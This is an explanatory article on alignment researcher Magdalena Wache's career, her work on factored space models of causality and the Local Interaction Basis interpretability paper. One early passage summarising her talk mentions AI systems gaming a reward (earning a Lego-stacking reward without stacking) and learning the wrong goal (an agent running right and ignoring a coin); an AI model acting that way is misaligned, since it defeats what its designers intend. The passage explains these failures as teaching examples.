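# Magdalena Wache: career and work in AI alignment research

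## Career and public record

Magdalena Wache is a researcher in AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Wache has published on the mathematics of causality, explaining and helping to develop a theory by Scott Garrabrant that describes cause and effect without the usual diagrams of arrows. *Factored Space Models* (2024), by Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues, presents this work most fully. Wache has also published on mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what computations a neural network performs from its weights and activations (the numbers that a layer of the network produces for a given input). *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024), an interpretability paper from the organisation Apollo Research, is by Bushnaq, Heimersheim and eight colleagues, including Wache.

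Nearly all of the dated record falls between October 2022 and December 2024. It consists of a grant entry, some forum posts, the slides and recording of a talk, and the two papers.

### The field and its institutions

In *The Technical AI Safety Research Landscape*, slides from a 2023 talk, Wache defines alignment as the work to "make AI robustly do what we want" and breaks the problem into steps. People want something, usually vaguely and inconsistently. Developers translate it into a mathematical function, a loss or a reward, and train the system on that. The trained system comes to want something, in a sense Wache marks as unclear, and then it acts.

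Each step can go wrong. Wache illustrates a failure in the translation step, which researchers call outer alignment, with a Lego-stacking task. The reward depends only on the bottom of the red block being as high as the top of the blue one, so a system can earn it without stacking anything. The example for inner alignment, which concerns the goal the system learns, is a game-playing agent that trained on levels with a coin at the right-hand end. When the coin was elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully but ran to the right and ignored the coin. Wache's example for the last step is a stop sign that some image classifiers fail to recognise. Wache adds that the scheme is a simplification and that researchers dispute whether the split between outer and inner alignment is productive.

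Agent foundations is mathematical and conceptual research on what agents are and how they reason. Wache's causality work belongs to this field, although the slides use a related term, "deconfusion", for the search for better ways to think about AI safety. Wache describes interpretability, by contrast, as hands-on and practical, with quick feedback loops, since researchers can test ideas on existing networks.

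Much of this research first appears on websites rather than in journals. LessWrong is a public discussion forum on reasoning and AI, and the Alignment Forum is its sister site for alignment research. The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants, many to individuals, for work meant to improve humanity's long-run prospects, including by reducing risks from AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that has long done mathematical work on agents. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs fellowships that bring ideas from the study of natural and social systems into alignment. Apollo Research tests advanced AI models for dangerous behaviour and has also done interpretability research. Marius Hobbhahn is its chief executive and co-founder, according to its *Team* page.

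### A stipend and a training programme

The earliest trace of Wache in this community dates from 2020. In a forum comment, they recall reading a post that year about a method for working through a to-do list, and say they have used the method regularly since. The comment is not evidence that they were doing research in 2020.

The first firm date in Wache's research career is October 2022. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), the Long-Term Future Fund's report on its grants from January 2022 to April 2023, lists a $62,040 award to Wache under October 2022. It was a stipend for nine months of part-time AI safety research to "test fit for theoretical research", or find out by trying the work whether Wache was suited to it. The stipend comes to roughly $6,900 a month. For comparison, the fund awarded David Udell $100,000 in the same month for a year of full-time alignment work,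 or about $8,300 a month.

It is hard to say how much weight to give the grant as a judgement of Wache's promise, because the fund published no reasons for it. Bergal and colleagues explain only some grants at length, and list Wache's in a single row of a table. The fund accepted 37.4% of all applications in the period, or half of those that passed a first screening. It raised its standard at the end of 2022, when money became scarcer, and estimated that the new standard would have excluded 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year. Wache's grant shows that at least one funder thought the experiment worth paying for, though the fund made it before the change, when its standard was somewhat lower.

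The same table lists several of Wache's later co-authors. Lucius Bushnaq and Avery Griffin received money to study modularity in neural networks (how far a network divides into separate working parts). Kaarel Hänni received money to continue a project on detecting what language models represent as true, and Hobbhahn received money for AI safety research before Apollo Research existed. All four became co-authors of the interpretability paper. Matthias Georg Mayer, a co-author of the causality paper, received a six-month stipend in November 2022. The fund also supported PIBBSS and gave $316,000 to SERI MATS, the training programme that Wache attended.

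SERI MATS, now called MATS, pairs newcomers to alignment research with established mentors. Bergal and colleagues recall that when it started, junior researchers had few other ways to try the work, and many mentorships began with cold emails or meetings at conferences. Wache lists a project from the programme, "Neural Network Theory for Interpretability", on a slide headed "My Work". No write-up of that project under Wache's name is known.

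The programme also led to *Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* (Wache, 2022), a public post of 11 December 2022 that explains Garrabrant's theory with diagrams and exercises. The post came out of a workshop on distillation, the rewriting of difficult research so that more people can follow it. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher and one of the programme's mentors, led the workshop. The Alignment Forum's moderators selected the post for their curated list. When a reader's summary implied that the post introduced the theory, Wache replied that it was "just a distillation of existing work".

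In the acknowledgements, Wache thanks Leon Lang, Scott Garrabrant, Matt MacDermott, Jesse Hoogland and Marius Hobbhahn for feedback and discussion. Within two years, Lang and Garrabrant had co-authored the causality paper and Hobbhahn the interpretability paper. Wache therefore had contacts in both lines of research by the end of 2022.

It is less certain which MATS cohort Wache belonged to, and no public list confirms it. MATS ran a cohort in winter 2022–23 and counts Hobbhahn among its alumni. The date of the post and the thanks to Hobbhahn would fit that cohort, but they would also fit an earlier one whose members stayed in touch.

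### Organising, speaking and looking for work

In 2023 Wache's work expanded beyond research. About 70 people met in Berlin that spring to discuss AI safety. *What I learned at the AI Safety Europe Retreat*, written by a participant, gives the dates as 30 March to 2 April. Wache lists the retreat among their own work, under field building, and published a retrospective on it in April.

In September Wache spoke at EAGxBerlin, a regional conference of the effective altruism movement. The talk surveyed technical research on AI safety for people who already thought the problem important and wanted to know what researchers were doing about it. Wache posted the slides on the forums that month, and a podcast directory lists a 54-minute recording, *Technical AI Safety Research* (2023), under 11 November. Wache also posted a short case study on LessWrong about whether interpretability research can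 speed up AI capabilities.

The closing slides are the nearest thing to a CV that Wache has published. Besides the MATS project and the retreat, Wache lists two pieces of work funded by grants from the Long-Term Future Fund. These are the illustrated explanation of finite factored sets and an evaluation, which Wache calls current, of QACI, a proposal for writing down an AI system's goal mathematically. The evaluation does not seem to be public, but Wache did publish a by-product of it, a deck of digital flashcards for readers who wanted to learn the proposal thoroughly. Wache reported that one person had found the cards easier to understand than the original post.

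These entries do not fully match the fund's report. A nine-month stipend that began in October 2022 would have run out around July 2023, yet in September Wache still described the QACI work as grant-funded. Either a second grant or a later start would explain this, since October is when the fund made its decision, not necessarily when payments began. The explanation of finite factored sets is also attributed to a MATS workshop in the post but to the fund's money on the slide. Both could be true if the workshop supplied the idea and the stipend paid for the writing time.

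Wache ended the talk by saying they were looking for a job from about December 2023, in "research and/or organizing". At that point Wache had spent about a year on short-term funding, as was common for new alignment researchers. Bergal and colleagues note that MATS offers fewer natural routes into a managed job than an internship does, and that many of its participants went on to fund-supported independent projects.

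### The two papers of 2024

The interpretability paper, published in May 2024, introduces a new way of choosing the directions used to describe a network's activations. The method worked on small test networks but brought little benefit on language models. Bushnaq led the theory and coordinated the team. Stefan Heimersheim and Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill ran the main experiments, Dan Braun led the programming, Jake Mendel tested and developed the method through theoretical arguments, and Hobbhahn advised. The paper's contribution statement does not mention Wache. Bushnaq and colleagues list Hänni under Cadenza Labs and Griffin, Jörn Stöhler and Wache as "Independent", so Wache was thus an outside co-author on an Apollo Research project.

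The subject is close to that of Wache's MATS project, and Hobbhahn was already commenting on Wache's drafts in 2022. The project may have led to this work, but that is a guess based on the titles and names.

Wache had a much larger part in the causality paper, which came out in December 2024. Garrabrant and colleagues list Garrabrant, Wache and Mayer as equal contributors and credit Wache with writing most of the text. The other authors are Sam Eisenstat of MIRI, whose earlier ideas grew into the theory; Leon Lang of the University of Amsterdam, who worked on the presentation of the main proof; and Holger Dell of Goethe University Frankfurt and the IT University of Copenhagen, who gave guidance and edited the paper.

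Wache's affiliations on this paper are MIRI and PIBBSS. The paper does not specify whether each was employment, a fellowship, a contract or a research visit. PIBBSS is best known for its fellowships, so a fellowship there is a reasonable but unconfirmed guess. The change from "Independent" in May to two institutions in December does not prove that Wache joined them in between. The Apollo Research project had gone through much earlier versions before publication, and its label may reflect Wache's position when they contributed.

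These items are unlikely to belong to different people with the same name. The explanation of finite factored sets, the retreat retrospective, the talk slides and the interpretability paper all appear on one LessWrong account. The slides link that account to MATS and the Long-Term Future Fund. The causality paper continues the subject of the 2022 post, and Wache wrote it with two of the people thanked in that post.

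No known thesis, university page or biographical note describes Wache's education, and no known source documents a staff post at Apollo Research. There is no known publication or dated post by Wache from 2025 or 2026, so the MIRI and PIBBSS affiliations are known only as of December 2024, and Wache's current role is unknown.

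## Modelling causality without arrows

Wache's work on causality starts from a weakness in causal graphs, the standard tool for the subject. A causal graph is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, which represent direct influence and never form a loop. These graphs are useful because they show which variables must be statistically independent, meaning that learning one does not change the probabilities of the other. The rule for reading this off a graph is called d-separation, and it covers independence both outright and given the values of other variables.

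The d-separation rule goes back to Verma and Pearl in 1988. As *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models* (2026) states it, two variables are d-separated when every path between them is blocked. A known variable on a path blocks it, unless two arrows meet head to head there. In that case, the variable blocks the path until it or anything downstream of it is known. For example, rain and a sprinkler that can each wet a lawn are independent until someone sees that the lawn is wet. After that, evidence against rain is evidence for the sprinkler.

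Ideally, a causal graph meets two conditions. The Markov condition requires every d-separation in the graph to correspond to an independence in the data. Faithfulness requires the converse, that every independence in the data appears as a d-separation in the graph.

### When one variable is a function of others

Garrabrant and colleagues argue that, in general, no graph can meet both conditions when some variables are exact functions of others. In one of their examples, X is a collection of many quantities, Y is their mean, and Z is Y plus random noise. The natural graph is X → Y → Z. Z is independent of X given Y, since the individual quantities provide no further information about Z once their mean is known. Z is also independent of Y given X, because the mean can be calculated from the quantities.

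The problem comes from the intersection axiom, a property of d-separation. If a graph separates X from Z given Y, and Y from Z given X, then it must also separate Z from X and Y together with nothing given. That would make Z independent of the quantities it measures, which is false. A graph that shows both conditional independences therefore violates the Markov condition, and a graph that omits one violates faithfulness. The natural graph omits the independence of Y and Z given X.

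This happens whenever someone describes one thing at two levels of detail, such as the speeds of molecules and the temperature of a gas. Garrabrant was also thinking about agents. The introduction to *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), an episode of the AI safety research podcast AXRP, gives the example of a chess game, in which one player's guess about the opponent's next move influences the player's own move, which then influences the opponent's next move. A diagram that forbids loops handles this awkwardly.

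### Factors and histories

A factored space model starts with factors instead of arrows. Factors are separate pieces that can vary freely, and the possible outcomes are their Cartesian product, meaning every combination of their values. Two coins give two factors and four outcomes. A variable is any function of the outcome. Let X1 be the result of the first coin, X2 the result of the second, and XOR ("exclusive or") a variable that is 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ. The factored space includes XOR from the start, along with every other function of the coins, whereas someone drawing a causal graph has to decide whether to include it.

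The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines it. X1 has the history {1}, X2 has {2} and XOR has {1,2}. There is always a single smallest set, because if two sets each determine a variable, their overlap does too.

The simple definition of a history needs an extra condition to handle conditioning, which means taking some fact as known. Suppose we know that the coins match, so only two outcomes remain. Heads on one now guarantees heads on the other, so the coins are not independent. But the first factor still determines X1 and the second still determines X2. Under the simple definition, the histories of X1 and X2 would not overlap, and the theory would wrongly imply that the coins are independent.

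The full definition therefore sets two conditions on a set of factors. The set must determine the variable within the known event, and the event must split into one restriction on those factors and a separate restriction on the rest. "The coins match" does not split into a restriction on each coin, so X1 and X2 both have the history {1,2}. "The first coin is heads" does split, and given that event, XOR has the history {2}.

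Two variables are structurally independent if their histories share no factor. They are structurally independent given a third variable if this holds for each of the third variable's possible values. The two coins are structurally independent, but X1 and XOR are not, because both depend on the first factor. One variable comes before another in structural time if its history is contained in the other's. Each coin comes before XOR, and neither coin comes before the other.

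The model can handle the example of the mean as long as each quantity has finitely many possible values. It uses one factor for each quantity and one for the noise. Given X, the mean Y is fixed and its history is empty, so it shares no factor with Z. Given Y, the history of Z contains only the noise and the history of X contains only the quantities, so they don't overlap. With nothing given, the histories of Y and Z overlap, so the model represents both conditional independences without falsely implying that Y and Z are independent.

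A variable with an empty history is structurally independent of itself, which means that the given information fixes its value. *Qualitative Mechanism Independence* (2025), a separate work on dependence, notes that the usual axioms for conditional independence do not count "A is independent of A" as a valid statement.

### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem links histories to probabilities. A distribution factorises over the space if the factors are statistically independent under it. According to the theorem, two variables are structurally independent given a third exactly when they are statistically independent given that third in every distribution that factorises.

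If the histories share no factor, the variables are independent whatever probabilities the factors have (soundness). If the histories do share a factor, at least one choice of probabilities makes the variables dependent (completeness).

The coins show why the theorem needs the word "every". When both coins are fair, X1 and XOR are statistically independent: whatever the first coin shows, the chance of a match is 50%. They are still not structurally independent. Make the second coin 51% heads, and the chance that XOR is 0 becomes 51% if the first coin shows heads and 49% if it shows tails. (The paper's text biases X1 instead, but that leaves the independence intact.)

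If the first coin lands heads with probability p and the second with probability q, and heads counts as 1, the covariance of X1 and XOR is p(1 − p)(1 − 2q). Two-valued variables are independent exactly when their covariance is zero, so if the first coin can land either way, X1 and XOR are independent only when q is exactly one half. Their independence when the coins are fair is therefore a numerical coincidence, and almost any change to the second coin makes them dependent.

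The theorem generalises an older one, which establishes soundness and completeness for d-separation. A causal graph can be converted into a factored space model that has a factor for each variable under each combination of values its direct causes can have. Each factor represents the value the variable would take in that case. For a graph in which rain causes wet pavement, this gives three factors: whether it rains, whether the pavement would be wet if it rained, and whether it would be wet if it did not. Rain has only the first factor in its history, while the pavement has all three, so rain comes before wet pavement in structural time, as the arrow indicates. For the variables in the original graph, structural independence agrees with d-separation. The new model also covers functions of those variables, which the graph leaves out.

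### Wache's explanation of 2022

Garrabrant first presented the theory, in a slightly different form, in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021). A finite factored set is a set of outcomes expressed as a product of factors. Each factor is a partition, a way of dividing the outcomes into groups, and taking one group from each factor must pick out exactly one outcome. The four outcomes of two coins can be factorised in four ways. One uses a single factor with four values, and the other three each use two of X1, X2 and XOR. Nothing in the set itself makes the coins more basic than XOR, so any preference has to come from the probabilities.

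*Finite Factored Sets in Pictures* explains this version with coloured shapes. In one example, a set of eight objects has the factors colour, shape and fill, and the reader works out which of them are needed to place an object in a given group. Wache leaves out the definition of conditional independence for factored sets to keep the post simple. The last part is the most ambitious and drew most of the criticism. In it, Wache defines Z as the XOR of two bits, X and Y, and infers the direction of causation between X and Y from their probabilities alone.

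| | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **X = 0** | 1% (Z = 0) | 9% (Z = 1) |
| **X = 1** | 81% (Z = 1) | 9% (Z = 0) |

X and Y are dependent, because X is 0 in 10% of all cases but in only 1 in 82 of the cases where Y is 0. From these two variables alone, one cannot tell whether X causes Y, Y causes X or something else causes both. But Z is 0 with probability 10% whatever the value of X, so X and Z are independent.

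In Wache's account, a model must reproduce every dependence and independence in the data, including those of variables nobody thought to measure. X and Y cannot be the two factors, because they are dependent. A single factor with four values also fails, because X and Z would then share it. X and Z do work as the factors. The history of Y is then {X, Z}, which contains the history of X, so X comes before Y. Wache adds that the same order holds in every factored-set model of this distribution.

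This is the coin example in reverse. X and Z are two coins that each land on 1 with probability 90%, and Y records whether they differ. The analyst sees only one coin and Y, and infers that a second coin exists.

### Two objections from readers

One reader wrote a program in which Y causes X. It sets Y to 1 with probability 18%. If Y is 1, it sets X to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and if Y is 0, it sets X to 1 with probability 81/82. The program reproduces Wache's table, which raises the question of how the table could show that X causes Y.

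Wache agreed that Y causes X in the program, but replied that such cases have measure zero. Of all the ways to assign probabilities in a model where Y causes X, those that make X and Z independent take up no volume, just as a line on a sheet of paper has no area. If the even odds in the program are changed to 90%, for example, Z is 0 in about 17% of cases when X is 1 but 36% when X is 0. If X and Z are instead the independent sources, they remain independent whatever their probabilities.

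The reader accepted this as an explanation of what the method assumes, but others wanted a reason to believe the assumption. One pointed out that the known theorems about faithfulness apply under particular conditions, such as a linear model with randomly drawn coefficients, and that Wache had constructed Z from the other two variables. Wache conceded that the theorem's conditions did not hold here and that settling the matter would take a closer reading. Another reader observed that conditional independence itself has measure zero among all distributions, so an argument that dismisses measure-zero cases needs some care.

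These criticisms seem right as far as they go. The table establishes that X causes Y only when combined with the assumption that the independence of X and Z is no accident. Wache's inference is not unusual in needing such an assumption, since causal discovery with ordinary graphs often relies on a similar one, called faithfulness. The assumption here is stronger, however, because it covers every function of the measured variables. The moderator who selected the post for the Alignment Forum's curated list praised its exercises and pictures but was unsure about its emphasis on causal rather than temporal inference.

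The other objection exposed a mistake. To check the result with causal graphs, Wache had tried to exclude a hidden variable W that might lie behind Z by arguing that X and Y together must determine W. Matthias Mayer noticed that X and Z play symmetrical roles in the example, so Wache could not accept a graph with a hidden cause behind one of them and reject the same graph for the other. Another reader explained that variables can share a hidden cause without determining it. For example, a fire may cause both smoke from a kitchen window and screams from the house, but the smoke and screams don't settle whether there is a fire.

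Wache answered, "You are right, then my argument wasn't correct!" and edited the post, partly on the basis of an argument from the same reader. The new version does not assume that X and Y determine W. X and Y do determine Z, by definition. In the disputed graph, W separates Z from X and Y, so given W they can add no information about Z. W must therefore determine Z by itself. The hidden variable already contains Z, and the graph reduces to one in which X and Z are the causes of Y.

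### From the post to the 2024 paper

The theory behind *Factored Space Models* is mainly Garrabrant's. The paper's contribution statement credits Garrabrant with conceiving the framework and Mayer with reformulating it. Wache wrote most of the text and clarified the link to Bayes nets, which are causal graphs with probabilities attached. Wache had done similar work in the earlier post, which repeatedly translates between factored sets and graphs. The paper also covers conditional histories and conditional independence, which the post had left out.

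Mayer also stated the disputed inference more carefully. Mayer's *A Theory of Structural Independence*, posted in December 2024, two days before the joint paper, includes a similar toy example. Mayer limits the claim to causal models in which the independence is structural and not a coincidence of the exact probabilities. In any such model, the first variable must be an ancestor of the second. The assumption that Wache's readers had asked about is now an explicit part of the result, but the analyst must still judge whether it holds for a given set of data.

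### Limits and later work

The joint paper covers finite spaces and discrete variables. Garrabrant had left the infinite case open in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, because many of the definitions can be extended to it in more than one way. In 2022 Wache told a reader that Garrabrant had found three possible extensions. Garrabrant suspected that the theorem would hold for finitely many factors, even continuous ones, but not for arbitrarily many. That would allow a model of a point's position in space but not of a whole curve.

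Mayer has since removed part of this limit. *The Fundamental Theorem for measurable factor spaces* proves the equivalence for finitely many factors, each of which can take infinitely many values. *A Theory of Structural Independence* treats conditional independence in a similarly general setting, where the history can vary from one outcome to another and the theorem holds except on cases with total probability zero.

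The lack of a practical method for discovering causes is a bigger obstacle. A reader of the 2022 post asked how anyone would find the right factorisation, and whether that was easier than guessing Z directly. Wache replied that the procedure was not trivial and that, in the example, one suspects that X comes before Y and then proves it from the histories. She thought a formal procedure probably existed but did not know whether anyone had written it up. Searching every factorisation would soon become impractical, since a set of eight outcomes already has 1,681 factorisations and a model may use more outcomes than the data show. The 2024 paper does not provide an efficient method, but Mayer has described work on whether a computer can always settle such questions for finite cases, with efficient methods as the next step.

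A reader raised another difficulty, about interventions. Causal graphs are often used to predict what happens when someone forces a variable to take a particular value. If the model contains every function of X and Y, it is unclear what should happen to their XOR when someone sets X.

The possible uses in alignment remain suggestions. In the 2022 post, Wache named embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about), decision theory and the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows, but admitted not having looked closely at any of them. The 2024 paper also suggests applications to agents and to neural networks, where the meaningful variables may be functions of many internal numbers, but develops neither.

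Researchers can also handle exact functions, the problem that motivates factored spaces, while keeping the graph. *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, from August 2026, uses D-separation (with a capital D), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 1990. If a variable is an exact function of its direct causes, D-separation treats it as known once those causes are known. This is enough to handle the example of the mean.

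Factored space models do capture some independences that D-separation misses. For example, the two-coin setup could include a lamp that usually lights when the second coin is heads. Anyone who knows X1 and XOR can work out X2, so the lamp gives no further information about X2. D-separation does not detect this independence because it follows functions only from causes to effects. A factored space model detects it because the model contains the actual function, but the modeller has to know that function and write it down.

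Wache's explanation has been at least as popular in the alignment community as the work it explains. LessWrong's page of posts on *Finite Factored Sets* lists the explanation first, with 183 points from readers' votes, ahead of Garrabrant's introduction with 151.

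## The Local Interaction Basis paper with Apollo Research

Wache's other 2024 paper, written with Apollo Research, describes an attempt to find the meaningful variables inside a neural network, which the causality paper only suggests doing.

A single neuron in a network often responds to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. This makes neurons hard to interpret, although they are the obvious units to study. Each neuron produces one number for a given input, and that number alone doesn't show which of those things was present. Some larger parts, such as the attention heads that carry information between words in a language model, are also polysemantic.

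There is evidence that networks represent many properties as directions rather than as single neurons. If a layer has two neurons, its activations are points on a plane, and a property may correspond to a diagonal direction in that plane. Each neuron alone then reflects a mixture of properties. Researchers call such a direction a feature, and a set of directions for describing a layer's activations is called a basis.

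Bushnaq and colleagues considered two ways a layer's features might be arranged. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has dimensions, which can work if only a few are active at once. Sparse dictionary learning, the most popular interpretability method at the time, looks for such a set of features. The other possibility is that a layer has no more features than dimensions, but the features don't line up with the neurons. The team tested this second possibility, although some results already supported superposition. In a summary post, they explain that they wanted to start with the simplest version of their theory and to make a different bet from the rest of the field.

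A companion paper by Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, presents the theory. A network is degenerate when many settings of its parameters produce the same behaviour. For example, two of the matrices in an attention head affect the output only through their product, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the output unchanged. Degeneracy obscures what the network computes. The paper identifies three sources of degeneracy: directions in which a layer's activations never vary, directions that never affect the output, and neurons that switch on for exactly the same inputs. The Local Interaction Basis (LIB) is meant to remove the first two.

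### How the method works

LIB begins at the network's last layer and works backwards, because the directions it selects in one layer depend on those in the next. Each earlier layer goes through two rotations.

The first is principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that finds the perpendicular directions along which data vary most. The researchers subtract the average activation, rotate to these directions and discard any with almost no variance. They then rescale the remaining directions so that each has a variance of 1.

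The second rotation depends on the next layer. For every input, the researchers calculate gradients, which measure how much each feature of the next layer would change if the current activations moved slightly in each direction. The researchers pool the gradients from all inputs and find their singular vectors, which are perpendicular directions ranked by how strongly they affect the next layer. They rotate to the singular vectors, drop those with almost no effect and stretch the rest in proportion to their effect.

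In symbols, a vector of activations f becomes

Λ^½ V D^(−½) U (f − mean of f).

U is the first rotation and D contains the variances along its directions. V and Λ contain the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of JᵀJ over all inputs, where J is the table of gradients for one input.

A layer with two uncorrelated directions, a and b, shows how LIB differs from PCA. The variance of a is 9 and that of b is 1, and the next layer, which is the last, computes c = 2b. PCA ranks a first because it accounts for 90% of the variance. LIB first divides a by 3, so that both directions have variance 1. The gradient of c is then 0 along a and 2 along b. LIB therefore drops a and keeps b, stretched by a factor of 2.

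The second rotation matters when several directions affect the next layer. Suppose u and v are uncorrelated, each with variance 1, and the next layer computes 3(u + v) and u − v. Both u and v affect both results, which makes four connections. The singular vectors are the two diagonals, (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2. Each diagonal affects only one result, so two connections are enough.

The companion paper includes a proof that LIB always produces such one-to-one connections in a network made only of linear steps. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, so the gradients vary between inputs and a single rotation may not suit every input. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their choice as a guess at the best basis for a whole dataset, and have not proved that it always gives the fewest connections.

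Finally, the researchers draw an interaction graph, with a node for each feature and an edge for each connection between neighbouring layers. They measure the strength of each edge with integrated gradients. They scale a layer's activations up from zero to their actual values, average the gradient along the way and multiply it by the feature's value. The edge's strength is the root mean square of the results over the data. In the first example, the edge from the stretched b to c has strength 2.

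To test how sparse the interactions were, the team removed edges, starting with the weakest, as long as the network's performance stayed above a set level. A basis that needed fewer edges had sparser interactions. They used PCA as the baseline throughout.

### Results on small networks

The first test used networks that add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. Earlier researchers had found that networks learn this task by turning numbers into waves of a few frequencies, much like the positions of clock hands. The team trained five small transformers (the type of network behind modern language models) from different random starting points, or seeds, and all five reached 100% accuracy.

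LIB did best at leaving out irrelevant directions. The researchers inspected the first 25 features of the middle layer in each of the five networks and counted those that received connections but passed nothing on. They counted about 14 in total under PCA and 3 under LIB, though the paper's appendix lists 15 for PCA. They made this rough count by eye and expected some false positives. PCA also kept many irrelevant features in the final layer, but one could fix that simply by running PCA after the linear step that follows.

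The LIB features themselves were not clearly easier to interpret than the PCA features. A good feature in this task should mostly follow a single frequency, so the team counted how many of the ten most important features in each layer had more than 90% of their variance at one frequency. Across four of the networks combined, LIB had 61 such features and PCA had 63. In the fifth, LIB had 13 and PCA had 5, so LIB's apparent advantage depends on one network.

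The results for interactions were mixed too. To keep accuracy above 99.9%, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA across the attention layer in all five networks, but across the multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer in only three. The team also looked for modules, groups of features that interact mostly with each other. In the network chosen as the clearest example, with a tuned setting, the modules mostly separated the frequencies. The modules in the other networks were less clear, and the team concluded that its search for modules was unreliable.

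LIB performed better on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The team trained five networks with two hidden layers of 60 neurons each. In every layer and for every seed, LIB needed fewer edges than PCA to keep accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of the original. In the network the team examined most closely, 25 edges between each pair of layers were enough. The networks were weak classifiers, however, with accuracies of 46.6% to 48.4%. A simple statistical model working on the pixels reaches 41%, and a basic convolutional network can reach 87%.

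LIB also isolated a direction in each layer that separates animals from vehicles. The researchers scored it by AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random animal above a random vehicle, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The direction in the final layer scored 0.932, compared with 0.946 for the network's full output. PCA spread the same distinction over several directions.

The true label, animal or vehicle, explained only 54% of the variance along this direction. The rest could be noise or serve a second function. To find out which, the researchers replaced each image's value along the direction with the average for its true category. Accuracy rose from 47.6% to 54.6%.

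The rise is good evidence that the network uses the direction to tell animals from vehicles. The correction gave the network part of the right answer, so the rise isn't an improvement in the network's own ability. The direction could also have a second function, since the benefit of the true labels could outweigh the loss of other useful information.

### Results on language models

The larger of the two language models was GPT2-small, which has 85 million parameters in 12 layers. The other, TinyStories-1M, has one million parameters and generates simple children's stories.

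In GPT2-small, the researchers could remove 80 to 95% of the interactions in either basis while the loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by less than 0.1. They call an increase of 0.1 fairly large and used it only as a threshold for comparison. In some layers, they could remove slightly more interactions with LIB than with PCA, but the results were noisy. On TinyStories-1M, LIB was consistently sparser than PCA in the attention and MLP layers.

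The difference between the models could be due to the amount of data as well as model size. The team calculated gradients on 500 sequences of text for GPT2-small, which took about 24 hours of processor time, and on 50,000 sequences for TinyStories-1M. It did not repeat the GPT2-small test with more data, because even an increase in removable interactions from about 80% to 90% would have left the graph too dense to read.

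The interpretability results were more disappointing. The first four LIB directions in GPT2-small were interpretable, but they tracked only a word's position in the text, which explained about 97% of their variance. One indicated whether a word came first, another grew steadily with position, and the other two rose and fell in waves. PCA found much the same directions.

Most of the other directions were hard to interpret. Feature 109, for example, was most active on the word "Hawk" in the name of a graphics card and on surnames beginning with H. Neither pattern explained the texts on which the feature was moderately active, so an interpretation based only on the strongest examples would probably have been wrong. The team found no modules in the language models. PCA was a weak baseline. The researchers also had the impression that features from sparse dictionary learning are easier to interpret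 than those from LIB.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that LIB is promising on toy models but does not achieve its goal on language models. They suspect they were wrong to assume that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Rotating a two-dimensional space gives only two directions, so if a network has packed three features into that space, at least one direction must mix them. Language models may need to represent far more features than their layers have dimensions.

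A reader of the summary post suggested saturation as another possible cause. When parts of a language model saturate, small changes have no effect, so the gradients can miss a real connection. Someone who was apparently one of the researchers replied that measuring gradients over a whole range of activations had given similar results, and again named superposition as the most likely explanation. No experiment in the paper isolates superposition as the cause.

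### From activations to weights

Several of the researchers then changed what they were trying to decompose. In January 2025, Bilal Chughtai and Lucius Bushnaq published *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research. They argue that studying each layer's activations in isolation tends to reveal patterns in the data rather than the features the network uses.

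One of their examples is a layer of ten neurons that approximates the square of a number. The next layer uses a single combination of the ten activations, but nothing in the activations distinguishes that combination from others, so PCA would probably return other directions. A reader pointed out that applying PCA to the gradients recovers the right combination, which is essentially LIB's second step.

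LIB is therefore not a main target of the criticism, and Chughtai and Bushnaq list methods that combine activations and gradients among those that use more of a network's structure. But in a harder version of the example, 40,000 neurons compute 80,000 functions, so LIB could not give each function its own direction.

Some readers thought the argument too strong, since researchers can find a feature from activations first, then alter it and see whether the output changes. Defenders of the post replied that anyone who needs the network's later computations to identify its features has already conceded the main point. They also agreed that the post's examples were not conclusive, which is why its title includes the word "may".

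The researchers' alternative, proposed in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025), was to split a network's weights directly into components that add up to the original network. Each component should be simple, and the network should need as few of them as possible to process any one input. If a network stores a fact across several layers, such as that the sky is blue, a single component could contain it, and removing that component should not change the output when the fact is irrelevant. The method recovered the known components of toy networks, including one that computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. It needed too much memory for real models, since each component could take up as much as the whole network.

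In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) reduced the amount of computation by dividing each weight matrix into much simpler pieces. A learned function predicts which pieces are needed for an input, and training shrinks the others by random amounts to check that the output stays the same. A matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so the method does not share LIB's assumption about dimensions. They still tested it only on toy models.

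In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) decomposed the first full language model in this line of work. It had four layers and 67 million parameters, not much smaller than GPT2-small. They searched for the combinations of pieces whose shrinking was most likely to disrupt the output, instead of shrinking pieces at random. Many of the resulting pieces were easy to interpret. The team traced how some of them help the model close brackets and choose between pronouns such as "his" and "her", and changed its predictions of emoticons by editing a single piece.

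This is a much better result on a language model than LIB achieved. It fits the idea that LIB's assumption about dimensions was the problem, but the newer method differs from LIB in too many other ways to confirm this. The newer method also has weaknesses. A search for a harmful combination removed only pieces that the method had classed as unimportant, yet the altered model's predictions differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps and 40.2 after 320. The team's diagrams show which pieces influence which others, but not the exact calculation between them.

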